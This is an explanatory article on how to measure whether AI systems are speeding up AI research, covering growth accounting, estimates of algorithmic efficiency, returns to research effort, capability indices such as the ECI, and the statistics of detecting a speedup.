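# Measuring whether AI systems are accelerating AI research

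## What would it mean for AI to speed up AI research?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now use their own models for a good deal of this work. The idea of machines improving machines dates back at least to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". Experts disagree about whether these companies' current use of AI is an early stage of anything like that. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes some observers who see the start of a self-reinforcing loop and others who see something about as mundane as the move from machine code to modern programming languages. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly due to people using "speeding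 up" to mean several different things.

### How an AI company makes progress

A training run produces a large AI model by using thousands of chips and enormous amounts of data to adjust the model's internal numbers. The computation this takes is called training compute. A company can get a better model by using more training compute or by finding methods that use the same amount more effectively.

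Research staff work on finding those methods every day. Someone proposes a change, such as a different model architecture or a new way of rewarding correct answers, then writes the code, tries the change on a small model, and compares the result with the same model trained the old way. Most changes do nothing useful. The team tests the promising ones again at larger scale and adds those that work to a core training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes roughly this process. It also includes the supporting work of writing evaluations, building infrastructure to test ideas at scale, and catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training. A failure at any of these steps can hold up all the others.

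Testing ideas takes a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the other 90% was experiment compute, meaning computation used to try things out. The supply of chips therefore limits how many ideas researchers can test, however many good ones they have.

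Toner and colleagues divide the work between research engineers, who write experiment code, watch runs for crashes, fix bugs and assemble datasets, and research scientists, who come up with hypotheses, interpret odd results and decide which ideas get computing power. AI systems started with the engineering work, and that is where they have helped most so far. Most of this help now comes from agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, running code and reacting to the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. At OpenAI, by mid-August 2026, agents put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

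The agents' abilities are uneven. According to OpenAI figures reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

Proposing ideas is the part of AI research where people still do the most. Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote between January and August 2026 was high-level planning. There are exceptions, though they have limits. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They came up with hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with each other. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct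 answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97%, using roughly $18,000 of computing. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

### Four claims that sound alike

"AI is speeding up AI research" can mean that AI does much of the work, that researchers get more done, that research yields more, or that capabilities rise faster. People shift between these meanings without noticing, even though each claim can be true while the next is false.

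The claim that AI does much of the work is the easiest to establish and the least informative. Compilers have written nearly all of the world's machine code for decades, yet nobody describes software engineering as automated because of it. Measuring AI's share of the work also requires a list of tasks, and until recently nobody had a good one. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is a first attempt. It lists over sixty tasks, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, each with a rating from 0 (no use of AI) to 5 (AI does it end to end). Even a high average rating wouldn't show how much time AI saves. Researchers may spend hours checking an agent's work, and Toner and colleagues point to a study in which AI tools made software developers slower. AI also does some work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class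 of errors at Anthropic, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The company had been content to leave that job undone, so counting it as four years of labour would overstate its value.

If researchers do get more done with AI, the gain can be expressed as researcher uplift, which is how many times more work a researcher gets through with AI than without it. The median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff was about four, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Even if uplift were four, discoveries would not necessarily come four times as fast, because faster coding does not increase the supply of chips for experiments. Human review of code has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and staff there now produce far more ideas than the company has capacity to pursue. The additional experiments are also likely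 to be ones that researchers would have ranked lower, and so worth less on average. OpenAI similarly warns that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with growth in its own counts of code and experiments.

The claim that research yields more is about algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capabilities. If a new method matches last year's model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Capabilities depend on both efficiency and training compute, and the product of the two is called effective compute. If a company's training compute grows fourfold each year and its efficiency triples, its effective compute grows twelvefold. Suppose AI agents then raise the growth in efficiency to fourfold, but an electricity shortage in the same year limits the growth in compute to threefold. Effective compute still grows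 twelvefold, so capabilities rise as fast as before even though research is yielding more.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how the link can also fail when there is limited room for improvement. If the code that drives a chip already achieves 50% of the performance the hardware can deliver, even the best agent can only double that performance.

Capabilities can also rise faster for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places models on one scale using their scores on many benchmarks. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the best score rose by 14 points a year from then on, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. When this faster growth began, Claude was writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code.

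Company reports do not always distinguish researchers' productivity from AI capabilities. OpenAI's follow-up of November 2026 lists lines of code, numbers of experiments and its own version of the ECI together as "outputs", although code and experiments are evidence of how much researchers get done and only the index measures capabilities.

### A higher level, a faster rate, a rising rate

"Faster" is also ambiguous. The invented numbers below show a capability index that would gain 10 points a year without AI help, and three ways AI help might change it.

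| Year | No AI help | One-off gain | Faster rate | Rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| 3 | 130 | 140 | 160 | 190 |
| 4 | 140 | 150 | 180 | 240 |

If AI produces a one-off gain by clearing a backlog of easy improvements, the index gains 20 points in the first year, then returns to its old pace of 10 points a year from a higher level. If AI raises the rate of progress once and the new rate holds, the index gains 20 points every year. If the rate keeps rising, the index gains 20 points in the first year, then 30, 40 and 50. The acceleration factor is the current rate of progress divided by the rate in an earlier reference period. It is 2 in the first year in all three cases. It then drops to 1 after the one-off gain, stays at 2 with the steady faster rate, and climbs to 5 by the fourth year with the rising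 rate.

The three cases look identical after one year. That makes it hard to tell in late 2026 which one we are in, because the agents that do most of this work are only a year or two old.

A company that hires more people and buys more chips every year can make progress at a rising rate without any help from AI, so a rising rate does not prove that there is a runaway feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only for progress that keeps speeding up while human labour and computing power stay constant.

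### Growth accounting

Economists have an old method for a similar problem. When a country produces more than it did the year before, they use it to estimate how much of the increase came from more machines and hours of work, and how much came from using them better.

Robert Solow set out the standard answer in 1957. Write output as Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour, and A is total factor productivity, or TFP: output per unit of all the counted inputs together. In growth rates the equation becomes a sum, and rearranging gives

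growth of TFP = growth of output − α × growth of capital − (1 − α) × growth of labour.

The weight α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. In an example economy, output grows 3%, capital grows 4% with a share of 0.35, and labour grows 1% with a share of 0.65. Capital accounts for 0.35 × 4 = 1.40 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.65 × 1 = 0.65 points. The residual is the remaining 3 − 1.40 − 0.65 = 0.95 points.

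The weight of 0.35 is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Here 1% more capital, with labour unchanged, raises output by 0.35%. Using an input's share of income as its elasticity assumes that firms keep buying each input until the last dollar spent on it adds as much output as the last dollar spent on any other. If firms do this badly, the weights will be wrong, and so will the residual.

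Official statisticians do this for real economies every year. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) splits average US growth of 2.33% a year between 1997 and 2024 into 1.10 percentage points from capital, 0.58 from labour and 0.65 from TFP.

Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, notes that economists generally regard TFP as the best available proxy for technological progress. But in 1956 Moses Abramovitz called the residual a measure of our ignorance. Both descriptions are fair. TFP isn't observed directly but is what remains after the subtraction, so any error in the other terms ends up in it. If statisticians missed some software and capital in the example actually grew 5%, the residual falls from 0.95% to 0.60%, although the economy's technology hasn't changed. The US accounts, for example, show construction productivity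 falling for 27 years, and economists still disagree about whether builders got worse, regulation got heavier, or the numbers are wrong.

Estimates of algorithmic progress share the weakness, since they too are largely what remains after subtracting the growth of training compute.

Elasticities also give an exact test for self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles while the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. If the improvement made each year also doubles, the elasticity of new improvements to existing efficiency is 1, and efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate. If the yearly improvement less than doubles, the elasticity is below 1 and growth slows. If it more than doubles, the elasticity is above 1 and growth speeds up without more researchers or chips. The elasticity is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, as Cunningham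 and colleagues note, and steady progress in those industries has taken ever more research effort.

AI adds a second route, in which better algorithms make more capable models and those models find better algorithms. Whether progress accelerates depends on the combined strength of both routes. Full automation of research therefore doesn't guarantee an acceleration, contrary to what Good thought. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI systems get better at finding them, progress still slows down.

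### Why the answer matters

Forecasts of takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, depend heavily on the strength of this loop. Under some economic models, automated research could compress many years of progress into months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Other forecasters expect the loop to fade, or to run into tasks that AI cannot do. Cunningham and colleagues judge that the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger. Toner and colleagues found that each camp at their workshop could explain away evidence against its view by saying that a bottleneck was about to slow progress or about to disappear. Better measurement will not settle this argument quickly, but it would narrow what the two sides can claim about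 the present.

Companies have also made promises that depend on whether AI is speeding up AI research. OpenAI says it will slow or stop the development of systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, and it treats automated research as an area where progress may have to wait for safety work. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company describes as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026), includes a threshold for AI-driven research. Anthropic had to clarify the threshold after readers noticed that a "doubling" could refer to capabilities or to researchers' productivity. A company that watches only for full automation may notice an acceleration too late, because AI research could accelerate substantially while people are still doing part of it. METR (2026) raised this objection to the case Anthropic made in its February 2026 risk report.

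## How is growth accounting applied to AI progress?

The most direct way to apply Solow's method to AI is to replace national output with a measure of AI progress, and machines and workers with computers and researchers. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, did this for several decades of US data. They counted the country's stock of computing power as capital and people in relevant computing occupations as labour. They weighted computing by the share of research organisations' output that does not go to payroll, about 0.20. Computing power doubled roughly every two years. With a weight of one fifth, that growth contributes a doubling of output every ten years, which is about how fast AI papers and patents grew. Their index of benchmark results grew much faster, doubling every two and a half to three years.

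Growth accounting for AI is hard to do in a single step, partly because training compute improves one particular model, while experiment compute leads to methods that improve every later model. Most work on frontier AI therefore splits the accounting into two stages. The first stage subtracts growth in training compute from growth in capabilities, and the residual is growth in algorithmic efficiency. The second stage treats that residual as the output of research and compares it with growth in research effort, so any mistake in the first stage carries over into the second.

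### Subtracting training compute

Suppose a company's effective compute grew twelvefold in a year while its training compute grew fourfold. Dividing one by the other leaves a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Growth accountants usually work in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

ln 12 − ln 4 = 2.485 − 1.386 = 1.099 = ln 3.

Training compute accounts for 56% of the growth in effective compute (1.386 out of 2.485) and algorithmic efficiency for 44%. The subtraction needs no weights like the α in Solow's formula, because effective compute is defined as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency.

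Researchers observe AI capabilities, but they don't observe effective compute directly. The 2026 paper *From AGI to ASI* multiplies estimates of growth in hardware, investment and algorithms to get growth in effective compute of about tenfold a year. Because this total already includes the estimate for algorithms, it cannot be used to check that estimate. Calculating effective compute from capabilities instead requires a conversion rate, which is the number of points that extra training compute adds on a capability index when methods stay the same.

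Cunningham and colleagues use an exchange rate of about 15 ECI points for each tenfold increase in training compute. If the best model gains 16 points in a year, effective compute has grown about twelvefold. Dividing by fourfold growth in training compute leaves a threefold gain in efficiency. Fairly modest errors in the exchange rate can substantially change this estimate of algorithmic progress. If the correct rate were 12 points, the same 16-point gain would mean nearly 22-fold growth in effective compute and more than fivefold growth in efficiency. At 20 points, it would mean about sixfold growth in effective compute and 1.6-fold growth in efficiency.

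### From threefold to tenfold

The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, and measured capabilities by loss, which is a model's error when it predicts the next word of a text. They started from a scaling law, a formula that other researchers had fitted to training experiments:

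loss = c + a/N^p + b/D^q.

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of text it trains on, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then let N and D grow by a fixed percentage for every year of progress, so that a 2022 model behaves as if it had more adjustable values and more training text than it really has. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates together give the growth of algorithmic efficiency.

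"Algorithmic progress in language models" compares about 90 versions of its formula by how well each predicts the loss of models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, so efficiency grows a little under threefold a year. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold growth a year.

That figure is out of date because it ends in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. It also covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, in which developers train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems.

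Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a measure closer to practical work: METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. To isolate the effect of compute on time horizon, they compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share methods but differ in training compute. They estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues treat this estimate as covering the whole development process, but it probably reflects mostly pre-training because companies publish so little about post-training compute.

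Estimates from broad sets of benchmarks are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which presents the statistical framework behind the ECI, estimates about sixfold a year with its main method, and tenfold and twentyfold with two alternatives. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. When reasoning methods first appeared, they alone improved efficiency about tenfold on some mathematics and science benchmarks.

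MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate, growth of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It tracks the models that used the least training compute to match each capability level after another model had reached it. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But someone had to train the original first, so catch-up growth is a poor measure of how fast the frontier moves.

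All of these estimates rest on little data. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that extrapolating from that pair would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5 every month, or about 240 million every year.

Ho and colleagues assumed in 2024 that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) shows how this assumption can distort the result. Developers decide how much training data to use after seeing how good their methods are. If those with better methods need less data, models trained on little data will perform surprisingly well. A formula fitted to such models underestimates how much data improves performance and overestimates how much performance improves with time. Adding more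 models to the dataset would not fix this bias.

Experiments with fixed methods put the exponent on data at about 0.37, while the historical fit gives 0.04, which suggests that the historical estimate is biased. The estimated rate of progress has this exponent in its denominator, so a simple correction cuts the growth rate by a factor of nine, from threefold a year to about 13% a year. Whitfill stresses that this correction is rough. Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap in exponents to the scale of the models in their dataset. The bias can also go the other way if the developers with the best methods also have the largest datasets. In one of Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appears as 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the bias.

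### What produced the residual

Stage two asks how much research it took to get this growth. The usual starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in which the flow of new ideas depends on the people looking for them and on the ideas they have already found. Applied to AI, with A for algorithmic efficiency and R for research effort, it reads

yearly improvement in A = constant × R^λ × A^(1−β).

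The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, since people working in parallel often try the same things. If λ is 0.5, doubling the flow of improvements takes four times the effort. The exponent β describes how much harder further improvements become as efficiency rises, and 1 − β is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to existing efficiency. R combines human researchers, AI labour and experiment compute in a single index, and measuring it properly is a large problem in itself.

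Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, written g_A:

g_A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β).

The next step is to ask how g_A itself changes over time. With g_R for the growth rate of research effort,

growth of g_A = λ × g_R − β × g_A.

More research effort raises the pace of progress. Progress itself lowers the pace, since every idea that researchers use up leaves a harder one to find. When the pace is steady the left side is zero, and rearranging leaves

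g_A / g_R = λ / β.

Cunningham and colleagues derive this ratio, the return to research, without assuming that the exponents stay fixed forever. The formula needs only two growth rates, so nobody has to count ideas or estimate λ and β separately. Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency and research effort to have each tripled every year, which gives a return of ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

If research effort did triple every year, the estimates of efficiency growth above imply very different returns.

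| Estimate of efficiency growth | Growth per year | Implied return to research |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1.6 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2.1 |

A return of 1 would mean that doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency. With a return of 2.1, efficiency would more than quadruple. These differences matter a lot for forecasts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a model in which knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress can become self-sustaining, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

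Dividing growth rates is also a crude way to estimate the return. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) apply more careful statistical methods to several kinds of software. For computer chess, which has the best data, they estimate a return of 0.825 and find that simple division probably overestimates it substantially. Their 90% intervals for other fields are very wide: 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision, 0.5 to 3.7 for the efficiency with which game-playing and robotics systems learn from experience, and 0.2 to 3.1 for linear programming. Their interval is entirely above 1 only for SAT solvers, which are programs that solve logic puzzles.

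### Progress that is not steady

Steady progress in Jones's model requires research effort to keep growing. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors documented this across many industries in their 2020 paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* In semiconductors, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Progress per researcher fell, but chips kept improving at about the same pace because the industry kept adding researchers.

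AI shows the same pattern in a more extreme form. If efficiency tripled every year while effort also tripled, then the growth that each unit of effort produced fell by two-thirds every year. If a company stopped expanding its research, its efficiency growth would soon slow. With λ and β both at 0.5, for example, it would drop from threefold to about twofold a year within twelve months. AI assistance has to offset this decline before it can speed up progress.

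A one-off boost to research effort also speeds up growth only temporarily. Suppose, with the same exponents, that new tools quadruple research effort overnight and effort then goes back to tripling every year. Efficiency growth jumps from threefold to ninefold a year, then falls to 4.7-fold after one year and 3.7-fold after two. Efficiency eventually settles at four times the level it would have had without the tools, but it grows no faster than before. Sustaining the faster growth would require the tools to keep improving.

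The result is different if research effort starts growing faster and stays at the faster rate. In the next example, both exponents are again 0.5, and effort tripled every year until AI agents raised its growth to sixfold a year. The true return to research is 1 throughout.

| Time since the change | Growth of effort per year | Growth of efficiency per year | g_A / g_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 3-fold | 3.0-fold | 1.00 |
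| Just after | 6-fold | 3.0-fold | 0.61 |
| 1 year | 6-fold | 4.2-fold | 0.80 |
| 2 years | 6-fold | 5.1-fold | 0.90 |
| 3 years | 6-fold | 5.6-fold | 0.96 |

Someone who divides the two growth rates just after the change will conclude that research has become about 40% less productive, even though the fastest progress in the field's history is about to begin. The simple ratio is therefore most misleading when AI starts to affect research. Cunningham and colleagues consider steady growth a reasonable assumption for the historical record, but they do not expect it to hold once AI starts to accelerate its own development.

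The full equation still works in that situation, and it doubles as a test for acceleration. The growth of efficiency is rising whenever

return to research × g_R > g_A.

An analyst can multiply the return from earlier, steadier years by the current growth of research effort and compare the product with the current growth of efficiency. Just after the change in the example, the product is 1 × ln 6 = 1.79 and efficiency growth is ln 3 = 1.10, so acceleration is under way before it shows up in the efficiency figures. This comparison might give only a little advance warning. Whitfill and colleagues, whose version of the model counts only experiment compute as research effort, calculate that efficiency growth gets halfway to its new steady pace within months because compute grows so quickly.

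The test makes the strong assumption that the return to research effort has not changed. If agents are good at finding small optimisations but poor at finding new architectures, effort could grow sixfold a year and soon exhaust the improvements they can find. The test also cannot distinguish the effect of AI labour from that of ordinary expansion.

### Compute that looks like efficiency

Both stages assume that a better method multiplies the value of training compute by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by trying to reconstruct the historical gains. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, efficiency would have grown 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without the main innovations of those years, such as better optimisers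 and better ways of encoding word order. Together, those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and the total was still below a hundredfold after adding others from the literature.

They found most of the missing gains when they varied the amount of compute. Until 2017 the leading language models were LSTMs, which read text one word at a time. Transformers, which process whole passages at once, then replaced them. In the experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute typical of notable models in 2023 gives a 352-fold gap. The Chinchilla scaling laws, which corrected how developers divide compute between model size and data, contribute another 3.7-fold, and their effect also grows with scale. Everything else they measured or took from the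 literature contributes 2.6-fold. Together these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two that depend on scale account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

So a large part of measured algorithmic progress may come from using bigger training runs to exploit a couple of old discoveries. An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues makes the point with two equations. The usual assumption is

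C = A × T,

where C is capabilities, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. An extreme alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. In the alternative, a better method helps only up to the point where there is enough compute to take advantage of it.

Suppose the alternative is true. Researchers have a method with A = 100 and train a model with T = 10, so capabilities are 10 × 10 = 100. The next year they invent nothing and train with T = 40, so capabilities rise to 40 × 40 = 1,600. In stage one, an analyst who believes that C = A × T will divide capabilities by compute and find that algorithmic efficiency rose fourfold, from 10 to 40, even though only compute increased.

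The alternative assumption also changes what automated research could achieve. Suppose training compute stays at 40 while AI agents improve the method from A = 100 to A = 1,000. Capabilities rise tenfold under the usual assumption, but under the alternative they do not rise until the company gets more chips.

The error carries over to stage two. If growth in training compute produced part of the residual, crediting that part to researchers makes the estimated return to research too high. Replacing threefold growth with 2.1-fold growth lowers the estimate from 1 to about 0.7, but this still credits researchers with gains that depended on larger training runs. Historical data do little to separate the two causes, because training compute and research effort have grown together for years.

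The measured rate of progress also depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each word. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

Cunningham and colleagues regard the case against C = A × T as conclusive. Epoch AI is more cautious, with some reason, because the largest LSTM experiments used about a hundred-thousandth as much compute as the training runs the paper extrapolates to. Scale also cannot explain everything, since capabilities kept rising in the year before Epoch AI's article even though training compute grew little. The evidence that scale matters is strong, but the 88% figure could easily change.

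Researchers may also have found methods suited to large training runs because their employers kept paying for larger runs. If chips became scarce, they might look for methods that work well at small scale, as university groups already do. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility. If it is right, progress need not depend on compute as much as the historical record suggests.

### Better data in the residual

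A second explanation of the residual is better training data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, notes that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI companies. Millidge objects to calling whatever remains after subtracting compute "algorithmic progress". The objection is fair, because stage one cannot distinguish a better algorithm from a better collection of text.

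Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran experiments to measure the effects of training data and model-building recipes separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a published recipe and a public collection of training text, then trained small models on combinations of the two. Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, while doing the same with the recipe improved it 3.7-fold.

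Moving both together improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, much less than the 44-fold obtained by multiplying the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that their innovations gave a 7.9-fold gain in combination, compared with the 21.7-fold expected from the individual results. Multiplying the reported gains of separate innovations is therefore a poor way to measure progress. The experiment is also relevant to Whitfill's correction, because progress of 57% a year at small scale is far below the threefold estimate but well above 13%.

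The result probably overstates the importance of data at the frontier. Small models have little capacity and benefit more from carefully chosen text. Many of the recipe improvements were valuable because they kept very large training runs from failing, which a small experiment cannot measure. Patel and Han acknowledge both points.

Growth accounting treats better data differently depending on where it came from. A better filter for picking useful pages out of an existing collection is an improvement in method, so it belongs in the residual. Text or exercises that a company pays experts to write are a purchased input, and an accountant should subtract them just as Solow subtracted machines. Synthetic data, which one model writes for another to train on, is partly compute. The usual estimates count the compute used to train the new model but omit the compute used to train and run the model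 that wrote the data, so they count some of the omitted compute's contribution as an efficiency gain.

The distinction also affects how much AI could speed up progress. According to Patel and Han, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt observed that many past improvements in data were the kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different selections of text and comparing the results. But most of the collections in the experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages. Filtering a fixed archive can improve the data only so much, and agents that got very good at it would reach that limit sooner.

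## Has AI progress sped up, and is AI the cause?

Growth accounting divides the growth in AI capabilities between training compute and better methods, so it requires a measure of capabilities. Most of the current argument about acceleration concerns one such measure, the ECI. In November 2026, METR used Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, to estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to, and guessed that AI accounts for most of the speed-up. The public evidence is considerably better for the speed-up than for its cause.

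### How the ECI works

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and it can only compare models within a certain range. Below that range every model scores near 0%, and above it every model scores near 100%. The ECI covers a wider range by linking benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. In the 2025 paper that introduced the method, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to fit the formula

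score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model scores 50% when C equals D.

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and an intermediate model scores 95%. On a hard benchmark, the intermediate model scores 5% and a new model scores 50%. If α is 1 for both, the easy benchmark puts the intermediate model 2.9 units above the old model, and the hard benchmark puts the new model 2.9 units above the intermediate model. The formula therefore places the old and new models 5.9 units apart, even though they have no benchmark in common. To get enough overlap, Ho and colleagues excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

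The units are arbitrary, because adding 10 to every C and D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. A score of 160 therefore doesn't mean twice the capability of a score of 80. Changing the units doesn't change the ratio of two growth rates, so people describe acceleration as a ratio. If an index used to gain 15 points a year and now gains 30, the ratio is 2 in any units.

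The ratio depends on the shape of the curve. The formula is based on the assumption that the difficulty of a benchmark's tasks follows a logistic distribution, but other distributions are possible. The table below converts invented scores from four successive years on one benchmark to capability under the logistic distribution and two others. The normal distribution has fewer extremely hard tasks than the logistic, and the Cauchy distribution has many more.

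| Year | Score | Capability, logistic | Capability, normal | Capability, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 3.0 | 1.7 | 6.7 |

The same scores show steady progress under the first assumption, a slight slowdown under the second and a steep acceleration under the third. The Cauchy case is extreme, and overlapping benchmarks help narrow the choice. But the conversion matters most for scores near 100%, which the best models now get on many benchmarks.

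"Twice as fast" also means something different when progress is measured by practical work. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task an agent can complete half the time. At the pace they measured for the best models, their fitted relationship implies that time horizons grow 7.6-fold a year. Doubling the pace on the index would raise that to about 58-fold a year (7.6 × 7.6). Even if the index rose in a straight line, time horizons plotted in hours would curve upwards.

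The choice of benchmarks also matters, because companies concentrate on different skills and a single number cannot show this. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. If a company gets better mainly at coding, an index full of coding benchmarks will show more acceleration than a balanced one. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks yet, so the difficulty of these benchmarks is hard to estimate, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates it. This makes the top of the scale, where any recent acceleration would appear, the least certain part. Anthropic's AECI includes the company's internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ECI.

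The size of the estimated speedup also depends on when it is assumed to have started. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it fitted one trend line to its older models and another to its newer ones. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 AECI points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at the later Claude Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28. The second estimate depended almost entirely on Mythos Preview, which was an unusually big improvement.

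### When a doubling becomes visible

Even with a perfect index, it takes time to tell a faster trend from a lucky run of models. Imagine an index that rises 1 point a month, with one new model each month. Individual models land above or below the trend, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Progress then doubles to 2 points a month, and an analyst fits a straight line to the models released since the change. The standard error of its slope, which is roughly the error to expect from chance, is

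standard error = 2 / √(sum of squared distances of the release dates from their average).

Four monthly releases lie 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 months from their average date. The squares of these distances add up to 5, so the standard error is 2/√5, or about 0.9 points a month. The analyst wants to detect a change of only 1 point a month, and four releases are too few to do that. With twelve releases, the squares add up to 143 and the standard error falls to about 0.17.

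| Monthly releases since the change | Standard error (points a month) | Size of the doubling in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 6.0 |

A speedup usually counts as detected when its estimated size is at least two standard errors. With six monthly releases, a true doubling of the pace of progress would meet that threshold only about half the time, so an analyst would want at least eight. The length of the period matters more than the number of models. Spacing six releases two months apart instead of one halves the standard error to 0.24.

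These calculations are optimistic because they assume the analyst knows the old slope and the date of the change. Someone who tries many dates and reports the most striking one will sometimes find an acceleration in pure noise.

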